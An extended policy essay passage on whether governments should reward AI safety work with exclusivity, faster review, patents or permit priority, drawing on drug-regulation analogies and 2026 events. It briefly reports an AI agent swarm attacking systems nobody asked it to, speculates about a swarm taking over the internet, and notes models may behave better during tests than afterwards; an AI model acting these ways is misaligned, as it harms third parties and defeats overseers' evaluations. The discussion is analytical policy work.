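A company can keep competitors from using its test data by not releasing it. But this also keeps the data from doctors, and from scientists who might find a danger the company missed. If another company wants to sell the same drug, it may have to repeat the trials. Some patients in those trials will then receive a treatment the first company already knows to be inferior.

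Data exclusivity should reduce the need for secrecy, since it still applies after a company publishes its data. But companies have other reasons to hold results back. Rivals could use them to design better trials of their own drugs or to seek approval in countries without data exclusivity, and bad results can hurt sales.

The record of pediatric exclusivity suggests that legal protection alone does not get results published. In 2006, Li's co-author Daniel Benjamin and colleagues reported that fewer than half of the trials that companies had submitted for the reward had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The FDA posted summaries of its reviews, which helped, but other researchers can't reanalyse the data from a summary.

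Unfavourable findings also take longer to reach doctors. In the 2025 study of legally required pediatric trials, it took an average of 5.7 years to add an approval for children to a drug's label, but 8.3 years to add a statement that the drug had not proved safe or effective in children. Doctors could be prescribing the drug to children in the meantime.

A government could make publication a condition of the reward. The FDA already specifies the trials it wants in each written request, so Congress could require the agency to withhold the six months of extra exclusivity until the company releases the full results, with patients' identities removed. The company would still be protected from competitors, and other researchers could check its work.

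## Whether AI developers invest too little in safety, and what a rewarded lead would change

A reward for safety work is worth offering only if AI developers would otherwise do too little of it. For neglected diseases, the shortfall was clear from how few drugs reached patients. A shortfall in AI safety work is harder to see, because frontier developers already do some without a special reward and publish little about what it costs them.

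### What developers spend

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write in *Racing to Safety* (2026) that AI labs spend "tens to hundreds of times more" on capability than on safety. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published a figure that allows a rough check of this claim. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes ways to track how developers divide their computing power. The company estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

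If everything else went into capability, the ratio of capability to safety was about 16 to 1, near the bottom of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's range. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-minded company, so the ratio may well be higher elsewhere. But the estimate covers a single week, and computing power is a poor measure of effort. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A team studying the inside of a model may cost far more in salaries than in computing, so the ratio in dollars could be well below 16 to 1.

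Publications are another imperfect measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model was used to classify each as safety work or not, based on its title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic, contrary to the companies' reputations. But the count gives a short post the same weight as a year's research, and Anthropic's share may have fallen because its product teams started to publish more.

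These figures don't prove that developers spend too little on safety. Frontier models are expensive to build, and good safety work might need only a small share of the total cost. Developers spend too little if more safety work would prevent more harm than it costs and they still don't do it. They have little reason to do it when most of the harm would fall on other people.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives an example of such harm, an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

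Suppose an accident like that would cost $200 billion, of which the developer would lose $10 billion through lawsuits and lost customers. A precaution that lowers the chance of the accident by one percentage point is then worth $2 billion to society but only $100 million to the developer. A developer that considered only its own profits would pay at most $100 million for it.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel make the same argument about system-wide failures, malicious use and loss of human control. This argument is a better reason than the spending ratio to expect developers to invest too little in safety, but it applies mainly to rare disasters.

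### Failures that cost the developer money

Developers pay for more of the damage when failures are common. A company won't keep buying a model that invents facts or deletes its files, so the developer loses sales until it fixes the problem. The prospect of losing sales gives the developer a reason to delay releasing a model that deceives its users or ignores their instructions, but little reason to fix a danger that customers would never notice.

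A developer may still act on such dangers for other reasons. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Amodei also describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then became more interested in the practice.

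Amodei has an obvious interest in describing Anthropic this way. The pause is more convincing because it costs the company money, but it covers release and not development, and Amodei calls a halt to development "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale filing, that Anthropic won't slow its progress unless the rest of the industry does too. Mowshowitz also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to build better AI. A company in that position may care a great deal about safety and still do less safety work than it would if its rivals slowed down.

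### One provider and several competing customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models what commercial incentives achieve by themselves. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. The chatbot saves each agency money but sometimes gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The model deals with everyday errors of this kind and leaves out catastrophic risk. It has four steps:

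1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It negotiates a fee with each firm separately.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and demand sets the prices.

Everyone looks ahead to the later steps, so Tsoy starts with the last and works backwards. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

Cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

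Here n is the amount of safety data the provider has used and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ is less than 1 because the provider's general data suit the firm's task less well than the firm's own data do. The cost after perfect training would be a. Errors initially add b to this, and they add less as training increases, especially if β is large.

Each firm adds training until another data point would cost more than it saves, which sets a target, K, for the total safety training behind its product. If the provider's work falls short of K, the firm makes up the difference, and otherwise it adds nothing.

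Competition pushes K above the level that would maximize the industry's profit. A firm with lower costs sells more, partly by taking sales from rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but they don't add to the industry's total. Drug companies likewise value a priority review voucher partly for the customers it lets them take from competitors.

Suppose there are five firms, β is 1, and the firms' products score 0.5 for similarity, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By Tsoy's formulas, K is then 53 percent above the level that maximizes industry profit and about 3 percent below the level that maximizes "market welfare", which is industry profit plus consumers' gains from the products. If the similarity score is 0.8, K is above both levels, and exceeds the market welfare level by about 9 percent. But market welfare doesn't directly include the harm that accidents do to consumers,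 so these firms are not necessarily doing more safety work than consumers need.

The provider may do too little training. Its training benefits every firm, but it earns money from that training only through fees, and bargaining leaves part of the gain with the firms. Suppose the provider sells subscriptions and gets half of the gain from each deal, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the firms also do some training, the provider does only a quarter of the training that would maximize the industry's profit. The firms would gain collectively by paying it to do more. But the provider pays for training before it negotiates any fees, and it can't collect the full benefit afterwards through separate negotiations.

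### What less competition would do

In Tsoy's model, a reward that reduced competition would not necessarily reduce safety work, even though competition pushes firms above the industry's preferred level. If the number of competing firms falls from five to two in the example above, K rises by about 21 percent, because each remaining firm sells more and has more to lose from errors. However, the provider does less training when it has fewer customers.

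An exclusivity reward would protect a frontier developer from rivals, but the provider in Tsoy's model already has none and may still underinvest, so a monopoly does not by itself solve the problem. Exclusivity could help by improving the provider's bargaining position. If the provider kept 80 percent of the gain from each deal instead of half, it would do 64 percent of the training that maximizes industry profit instead of 25 percent. Its customers would pay for this through higher fees.

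The provider's extra training might not make the finished products any safer. As long as the firms top up the total to K, they add less whenever the provider does more. The total stays the same, and the government would be rewarding safety work that replaced other safety work. Products become safer only when the provider exceeds K by itself. An official who examined only the provider would see no problem, because the provider's work would be new and would cost less than having each firm repeat it.

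A legal minimum for the finished product's safety works better in the model, because firms can't meet it by doing less when the provider does more. A minimum for the provider never lowers the total either. But if either standard is too strict, firms may stop using the AI or the provider may leave the market. Tsoy assumes that the regulator can enforce the rules perfectly.

These results apply to ordinary errors in a market with one provider. A government considering exclusivity would worry more about severe accidents and about several frontier developers trying to overtake one another, which is closer to the races that economists and computer scientists study.

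### Racing with and without precautions

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers racing for a large prize. A developer that takes safety precautions pays for them and moves at speed 1, while one that skips them moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins the prize, and they split it if they tie. A developer that skips precautions throughout the race has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

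When the prize is large enough to outweigh the other costs and benefits, the outcome depends on s and p. Two careless developers finish s times as fast as two careful ones, so as a pair they do better if:

(1 − p) × s > 1

If s is 1.5, this holds when p is below 33 percent. But a careless developer also beats a careful one to the whole prize. If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, it gains by skipping precautions whenever:

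3 × (1 − p) × s > 1

This holds until p reaches 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, both developers would be better off if both were careful, but carelessness tends to spread as developers copy whoever is doing best.

The lower limit of 33 percent is too high, because disasters in the model hurt only the developer that causes them. If a disaster also did outsiders harm equal to the value of the prize, carelessness would make society worse off whenever p was above about 17 percent. The developers' own incentives would not change, so the range in which they take too many risks would be wider.

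Han and colleagues then let careful developers give up some of their own speed to change a rival's. They can punish a careless rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or reward a careful one by sharing knowledge or staff, which speeds it up. If the punishment is severe enough, safe development prevails throughout the range where the developers' interests conflict with the common good, but punishment can also hold back innovation. In several scenarios, rewards sped up development and kept it safe, without the same danger of over-regulation.

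The result supports rewarding careful developers with time, because being careful delays them. But the reward has to be large enough. If precautions take six months and faster government review saves six weeks, the developer recovers only a quarter of the delay. The result supports market exclusivity less than it supports faster review, because in the model any careful developer can receive the reward, and only the developer that gives it slows down. Market exclusivity would hold back every rival, including the careful ones.

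*Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises work by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author comparing ways for a government or other outside body to influence such a race. One option is a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety research. Another is a subsidy on all of a developer's spending, available only if an auditor certifies that its plans will meet a set level of safety. A third is a penalty for developers that miss that level. All three generally promote safety better than subsidised computing power that developers can use as they like. The certified subsidy and the penalty can achieve more safety at lower cost than the safety-only subsidy.

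The likely reason is that a developer can respond to free safety research by moving its own money into capability. It can't do that with the certified subsidy, because it loses the whole subsidy if its plans fall below the standard. The certified subsidy also depends on how safe the developer will be after receiving the money. The summary warns against simply subsidising the developers that look safest, because they might become less careful once they had the money, and the developers left out might take more risks to keep up.

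An exclusivity reward for past safety research would pose both of those dangers. A developer could earn it with an excellent paper on interpretability and then rush its next model. To work like the certified subsidy, the reward would have to depend on the safety of the models the developer released during the exclusivity period, and it would need an auditor able to judge them.

### More time or a larger prize

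The best argument for a protected lead is that a careful developer could use the time for safety work. Amodei thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two for alignment research, which aims to make models do what people intend, before models become dangerously capable. Amodei wants developers to gain that time by slowing down together, partly so that none of them gives up its commercial position. Exclusivity could give a single developer similar protection. If rivals couldn't release a competing model for six months, the leader could spend those months testing without losing customers.

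A developer with a six-month lead might not spend it on safety work. It could train a more capable model instead, and Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's business plan suggests that it would feel pressure to do so. Amodei acknowledges that a company can do more to raise safety standards when it leads the field, but that being ahead also makes the whole field move faster.

The promise of exclusivity could also give developers more reason to skip tests while they compete for it. Suppose the first developer to release a new kind of model earns $10 billion and the second earns $6 billion. If skipping some tests raises a developer's chance of coming first from 50 to 60 percent, skipping them is worth $400 million, a tenth of the $4 billion difference. If a period of exclusivity then moves $3 billion from the second developer to the first, the difference grows to $10 billion and skipping the tests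 is worth $1 billion.

The government could refuse exclusivity to any developer that skipped the required tests. This would do much to ensure that developers ran those tests, but they would still want to qualify first and could save time by skimping on other precautions. The danger is greatest if only one developer can win, as with orphan drug exclusivity.

A government could avoid this by giving the same benefit to every developer that meets the standard. Faster review is easier to share than exclusivity, but each developer gains less from it when its rivals have it too, just as issuing more vouchers lowered their price.

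### Who would hold the lead

A protected lead would also give one company more power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. They are writing about agreements between companies, but the same suspicion would apply to exclusivity, since a leading developer would profit from protection whether or not that protection made anyone safer.

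Some developers have rules meant to limit the pursuit of profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of the company's directors. But a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If Anthropic received exclusivity, the public would depend heavily on a few people's judgment about how to use it.

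Exclusivity would also do more damage to competition in AI than it usually does in medicine. A company with an exclusive drug for a rare disease can still face a rival with a different active ingredient. A frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so a ban on competing models would affect customers in many industries. A narrower ban, only on models that worked in the same way, would be easy for rivals to avoid and worth little to the leader.

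The reward would tend to go to established developers, which already have safety teams and the computing power to test large models. A new company might have a safer design but not enough money to prove it. After several years of such awards, the government could depend on the same few companies for safety work, having held back their rivals.

How long the effect would last is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders and skip many of their costly experiments. Exclusivity would stop rivals from selling a competing model for a while, but they could still study the leader's work and train their own models, as generic manufacturers prepare copies before a drug's protection ends. If rivals did this, competition would return quickly once exclusivity ended.

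But a lead in AI may also help a company extend that lead. IT之家 reports that by August 2026 Claude was leading about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. A developer with six months of protected sales could spend the extra revenue on computing power and use its best model to help build the next one. A rival that started six months behind might be much further behind when the protection ended.

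## What governments could grant AI developers, and what it would be worth

Companies buy vouchers for faster drug review because the law requires them to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug. No US law requires AI developers to wait for a government review before releasing a model, although officials delayed some releases in 2026.

### The reviews that exist in December 2026

| Review | Mandatory? | How long it takes | Could a government sell a place in the queue? |
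|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No | No period set by law | No, developers can release without them |
| Government access under the US order of June 2 | No | Up to 30 days | Hardly, for the same reason |
| US holds on particular models | In effect | Weeks, with no deadline | No, there is no queue |
| White House accord of September | No | No date for auditors to finish | No, each company hires its own auditor |
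| EU AI Act, for the most powerful models | Yes | Continuing duties | No, there is no approval to wait for |
| China's registration of generative AI services | Yes | Can take months | In principle, yes |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in updated form. Developers may hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and considers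 this too little to assess models systematically. With so little money, CAISI could easily build up a backlog, but a developer tired of waiting could release its model anyway.

The president's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), added a second voluntary review, focused on hacking. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

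The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, but it does not ban one. Congress could still create such a requirement, and so could an agency with authority from another law. A developer promised a quick review under the order would also have no right to enforce in court if officials were late.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews in early August. Five weeks later they had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that critics fear Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.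 If so, the government is already giving some developers an advantage over competitors, but not in return for anything they could plan to do.

The government has also stopped models without having a standing procedure for doing so. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined three statutes in *Kicking the Tires* and doubted that any of them let the president force developers into a review. They proposed voluntary tests two or three weeks before release. On June 12 the administration used a different power, export controls, against Anthropic's Fable 5, which suspended access to the model worldwide. Sexton writes that officials issued the directive after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, and later lifted it without explaining what had changed.

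Two weeks after that directive, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners (CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026)). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials approved access one customer at a time. OpenAI complied and hoped for a general release within weeks (NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026)). ARI's plan for federal regulation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, criticizes the administration for "regularly preventing" releases based on criteria it has not specified.

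These delays cost developers money, so relief from them would be valuable. But the government can't offer a developer priority in a review queue, because no such queue exists. It could promise not to delay the developer's next model, but that would amount to agreeing to overlook a danger before knowing what it was.

A US promise also wouldn't bind other governments. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a report that the White House wanted US systems secured before the companies shared new models with partners. If British tests have to follow American ones instead of running at the same time, the total wait grows, and an American voucher shortens only the American part.

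The accord that six companies signed with the president in September imposes no waiting period. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3 the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the month. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no stated deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls should stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways".

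The EU's binding AI Act requires safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models (CGTN, 2026). But developers do the testing themselves and don't need the European Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model. The Commission can act against a model after its release, which gives developers a reason to comply, but it has no approval decision that it could speed up as a reward.

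China comes closest to having an approval process that AI developers would value getting through faster. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator if they offer the public a generative AI service that could sway opinion. This can take months, and officials could review a company sooner in return for safety work. However, the assessment largely covers the content a service produces, including political content, and passing it sooner helps only with sales in China.

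### Whether to build a gate

AI developers face no review queue now, but Congress could create one by requiring a license for each frontier model. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after they were "proven safe", as with drugs. The White House chief of staff soon played this down.

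Sexton argues that vetting should be mandatory because the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and because a developer can leave a voluntary review at any time. Sexton also argues that a statute would be fairer than the current ad hoc approach. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced no such directive, although Sexton considers its abilities similar to Fable 5's.

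Requiring a license would also encourage evaluations, even without a reward. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, explain that a regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would gather for itself, so the company has to test more to sell its product. The company also behaves better if it expects to bring the same regulator another product soon. Frontier developers release models often, so this second effect could be strong.

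But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval suits frontier AI yet. A regulator has to know what it is approving. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a developer or customer can retrain a model on new data or connect it to new software, and either change may alter the risk. The regulator would have to decide which changes produced a new model.

Drug regulators also know roughly which harms to look for. They have measured liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate its probability from large trials. Nobody has a comparable list of the harms a frontier model might cause. Red-teamers test for the dangers they can imagine and may miss others, just as banks' stress tests before 2008 left out a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than afterwards.

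Enforcement is the other main obstacle. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, but outsiders see little of what happens inside AI developers. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a regulator could probably detect it, at least within its own country, but a developer abroad could ignore the rules. Carpenter and Ezell don't think these problems are permanent. US drug regulation also developed gradually. The federal drug law of 1906 did not let officials block new medicines. Officials began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof that they worked in 1962.

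Opponents object to the delay itself. Out of Control blames the FDA's slow approval of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, for thousands of deaths a year, and argues that holding back a general-purpose model could do harm across the whole economy. If that is right, a license that created a month-long wait would harm everyone so that the government could let a few developers skip it. A license has to be justified by the dangers it catches, not by the chance to sell exemptions.

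Several proposals for federal regulation would create no queue even if Congress adopted them:

- OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate each model before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that CAISI could not block a model, and that the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. A voucher could then save no more than the time allowed for the evaluation.
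- The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, relies on licensed private auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Sexton notes that nobody would have to decide beforehand whether a model was fit for release.
- ARI would have government examiners supervise each large developer continuously, as the Federal Reserve supervises big banks. Its emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless officials went to court.

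Anthropic has proposed tests modeled on aviation safety, with the government able to block a model that fails. Of the four plans, this one is the most likely to leave a developer waiting for permission, so faster review would be worth the most under it.

### Faster review

The "AI Safety Charter" in Arbel's essay appears to be the closest anyone has come to proposing a tradable voucher for AI safety work. Companies that showed leadership in safety would get priority in federal purchasing, quicker security clearances, simpler compliance procedures and access to government data for safety research. A company could not sell these benefits, and Arbel does not say how much work would earn them. The charter therefore resembles the FDA commissioner's discretionary voucher more than the tradable one that Congress created.

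Faster review doesn't shut rivals out of the market or slow the spread of safety methods. The government could even speed up that spread by rewarding only published work. The voucher would have to shorten the wait before the examination, because shortening the examination itself could defeat the purpose of the reward.

Developers can reduce what they lose by waiting for a government review, which lowers what they would pay to avoid the wait. They can start the review while they are still finishing their own tests. If those tests take a month anyway, a 30-day review adds no delay. Developers can also use an unreleased model to write their own software and run their own research. ARI points out that models may reach dangerous levels of ability while only their developers are using them, so a review tied to public release could also come too late for safety.

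A government could let a developer release a model to more early customers, instead of letting it release the model sooner. Under the June order, officials help choose the trusted partners who see a model first. A developer with good evidence of safety might be allowed 500 early customers instead of 50. That could be worth a lot to the developer, but it would also give officials another chance to favor particular companies.

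### What one month is worth

Anthropic put its revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion in February 2026, or about $1.17 billion a month. Revenue has grown since then, and the results below rise in proportion to it. Assume that a new model raises a developer's revenue by 30 percent while it leads the field, and that the developer keeps half of the increase after paying for computing power. The lead is then worth $175 million a month, or $2.1 billion a year. Assume also that the lead lasts about six months.

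The gain from releasing the model a month earlier depends on what brings the lead to an end. A rival may already have its next model scheduled for a particular date. In that case the developer leads for seven months instead of six. With the formula used for drug vouchers and the same discount rate of 10 percent:

Gain = (2,100 ÷ 0.10) × (1 − e^(−0.10 × 1/12)) ≈ $174 million

Or rivals may need six months to catch up once they have seen the model. Then an earlier release also starts them on their way earlier, and the developer gets the same six months of extra profit one month sooner:

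Gain = 174 × (1 − e^(−0.10 × 0.5)) ≈ $8.5 million

When protection runs from the launch date, the gain falls by about a third for the drug in the earlier example but by 95 percent for the AI model. This is because a month at the end of a ten-year monopoly is worth much less today than a month at the beginning, while over half a year the two are worth almost the same. An AI developer that gains a month at the start and loses one at the end is therefore hardly better off.

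Real leads probably end for both reasons, because rivals train on their own schedules but also learn from what the leader releases. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected gain is about $91 million. At the upper figure, one month would be worth nearly as much as companies have recently paid to save four months on a drug. The gain is small compared with $14 billion, but a developer should still be willing to spend tens of millions of dollars on safety work that reliably earned it.

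The estimate depends most on how much extra revenue the new model brings in. If the model mainly replaces sales of the developer's old one and raises revenue by only 10 percent, the estimate falls from $174 million to $58 million. The calculation also assumes that the voucher saves a full month. That is the most it could save under the June order, and only if the model is otherwise ready for release.

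### A temporary bar on rival models

Market exclusivity would be worth far more than a month's head start, but it would also do much more damage to competition. The government would bar other companies from releasing a competing model for a set period, as the FDA does for orphan drugs. The June directive against Fable 5 showed that US officials can take a model off the market. But they acted on security grounds, and a government would need new legislation to remove one company's product as a reward to another.

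Congress would have to define which models count as competing. Orphan drug exclusivity applies to the same active ingredient, which a chemist can identify. If "the same model" meant one with the same weights (the numbers inside the model), exclusivity would stop only someone who had copied or stolen them. OpenAI and Google could keep selling their own models that did the same work. A bar on all models of similar ability would exclude those models, but officials would have to measure ability with tests, and rivals could aim to score just below the cutoff. A rival could also present its new model as an update to one already on sale, or serve customers from abroad. Regulators also could not recall weights that another developer had already published for anyone to download.

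The length of the term is just as hard to set. Orphan drugs get seven years of exclusivity, which suits a product that can sell for decades. Out of Control says that AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months", so a developer might replace its model five to eight times in seven years.

Suppose the extra profit from a model starts at $175 million a month and halves every six months as newer models appear. The total is $2.1 billion before discounting, of which the developer earns 75 percent in the first year and 94 percent within two years. Extending a ban on copies of the model from two years to seven would protect only the remaining 6 percent.

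Seven years of exclusivity would be worth much more to the developer if it also covered every later model that did the same work. Rivals would then be shut out for several generations of models, and one company could control much of the economy's AI. A term borrowed from drug law would therefore be either nearly worthless or far too generous, depending on whether it covered later models. A term of three to six months would fit the market better.

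Even a short bar on rivals' releases could slow the spread of safer products. The company that earned it might have the best research on one danger, while a rival's delayed model was better protected against another, and customers would have to wait for that protection. Rivals could still copy the winner's safety methods, but they could not release new products that used them until the bar ended.

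### Exclusive use of evaluation results

Data exclusivity would do much less for an AI developer than it does for a drug company. A generic drug contains the same active ingredient as the original, so the original's trials apply to it. Anthropic's tests of a Claude model provide little evidence about whether a Google model is safe, so Google could not use them to satisfy a regulator even if the law let it.

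Carpenter and Ezell also argue that AI systems vary so much that a regulator may not know how far a result from one applies to another. The FDA, by contrast, can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug.

Data exclusivity could matter for models with published weights, because many companies can run the same model and sell access to it. If the law required each of them to prove that the model was safe, they would all want to use the original developer's test results. The developer could charge them for the results, much as a drug company could license its trials. The fees might help pay for tests of models that earn their developers little directly. A hosting company could avoid the charge by running its own tests, which would probably cost far less than repeating a clinical trial. It could also alter the model slightly and argue that the old results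 no longer applied, though a regulator would want new tests of an altered model anyway.

Exclusive rights over the results should not extend to the tests themselves. If one company owned the best test for whether a model could help make a biological weapon, others might use worse ones, and nobody could compare their results. A result can also reveal a danger that other developers need to know about at once. When testers find a way past one model's safeguards, rivals should be able to try it on their own models the same day. At most, the government could safely protect a company's right to cite the results in its own application.

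### Patents on safety methods

Arbel suggests patents that would reward the safety method directly. Under Arbel's proposal, competitors could license the patents for modest royalties, so that the inventor gains a temporary advantage without delaying the method's spread.

Giving the inventor a lead over rivals conflicts with spreading the safety method quickly. The inventor earns only the royalty if rivals can license the method on the first day, but making them wait leaves their models without it in the meantime. A government that cares mainly about safety should allow immediate licensing and reward the inventor only with the royalty.

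The royalty could still be large. If five rivals, each with annual revenue of $14 billion, paid 0.1 percent of their revenue to use a patented method, the inventor would receive $70 million a year. Unlike income from exclusivity over a model, this income could last for much of the patent's 20 years, because a good way of training or monitoring models may remain useful through many generations of models.

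Patent royalties would be difficult to collect. A company uses a training method inside its own data centers, and the finished model may show no sign of it, so the patent holder could not easily tell who owed a royalty. Rivals could also change the method just enough to avoid the patent. US courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, which include mathematical formulas, and much safety research consists of mathematics, so some of the most useful methods might not qualify.

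A royalty also discourages some of the use that the public wants, because a rival with little reason to adopt a method that protects outsiders has even less reason if it must pay. A flat annual fee would be better than a charge for each model or use, because a developer that had paid for the year could apply the method everywhere at no extra cost. A legal duty to use the method would solve the problem, but rivals could not then refuse to buy it, and somebody would have to set the price.

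The best argument for patents is that companies might otherwise keep their safety advances secret. Arbel notes that they have a reason to do so if customers value safety. A patent application has to describe the invention, and every developer can learn from it once it is public. This benefit is largest for methods that companies would otherwise hide and smallest for the many that researchers already publish, which rivals now use for free but would have to pay for under a patent.

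Arbel's own leading example is Volvo, which in 1959 effectively gave its three-point seat belt to the rest of the industry. Volvo estimates that the belts have since saved more than a million lives, and its reward was a reputation for safety. A royalty might have encouraged other inventors, but it would also have given carmakers who believed that "safety doesn't sell" another reason to leave the belt out.

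### Priority for data centers

Frontier developers already wait in queues for their data centers. A new data center needs permission to build, often an environmental permit for its generators, and a connection to the electricity grid. These queues have nothing to do with the safety of AI models, so a government could move a developer's project up the queue in return for safety work without shortening any examination of a model.

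The value of the place in the queue would depend less on when rivals release their models. Suppose the chips in a data center earn a steady profit for five years from the day it opens. Opening a month earlier would bring all of that profit forward by a month, which by the same formula is worth about 39 percent of one month's profit. For a model whose six-month lead runs from its release, releasing a month earlier would be worth only 5 percent of one month's profit. Rivals would lose little if officials had spare staff, but in a crowded queue every project that moved up would push another one back.

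In the United States, though, the federal government controls only part of the process. Local authorities decide on most building permits, and utilities and regional operators manage connections to the grid. The president also told agencies in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for large data centers, without any AI safety condition. Because every large project already receives this benefit, it can't reward the few developers that do more safety work. Many developers also rent computing power from other companies, so they would need the right to pass their priority to the companies building data centers for them.

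Faster permits would also create a safety problem, because they would give more computing power, sooner, to companies trying to build more capable models. As with any reward for past research, that research might not cover the developer's next model. The government could require the developer to set aside part of the added capacity for safety work, but it would then have to check how the developer used the chips for as long as the requirement lasted.

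## Whether AI safety work can be defined and verified well enough to reward

A drug company earns its reward when the FDA approves a drug or accepts that the company has completed the pediatric studies the agency requested, and outsiders can check that either event happened. AI safety work has no equivalent event yet. A government could base a reward on how much a developer spends, on whether it completes an evaluation, or on how much less often its model does something harmful.

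### Money spent

Spending on safety is easiest to verify when it goes to people hired only for safety work, because an accountant could confirm the payment from an invoice. For example, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour to think of ways to make models less deceptive or less likely to reveal private information.

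It is unclear whether training a model to follow instructions should count as safety work. According to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), common tests of alignment measure how helpful a model is or how well it follows instructions. Chen and colleagues count instruction-following as a general capability. Training a model to do what people ask makes it safer in some ways, but also makes it easier to sell.

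A developer could game a spending rule by relabeling its costs. If a voucher required $100 million of safety spending, a developer with a research computing budget of $5 billion could qualify by labeling 2 percent of it as safety. Auditors could confirm that the developer bought the computing power, but they would need to understand the experiments to tell whether it was used for safety work.

### An evaluation completed to a set protocol

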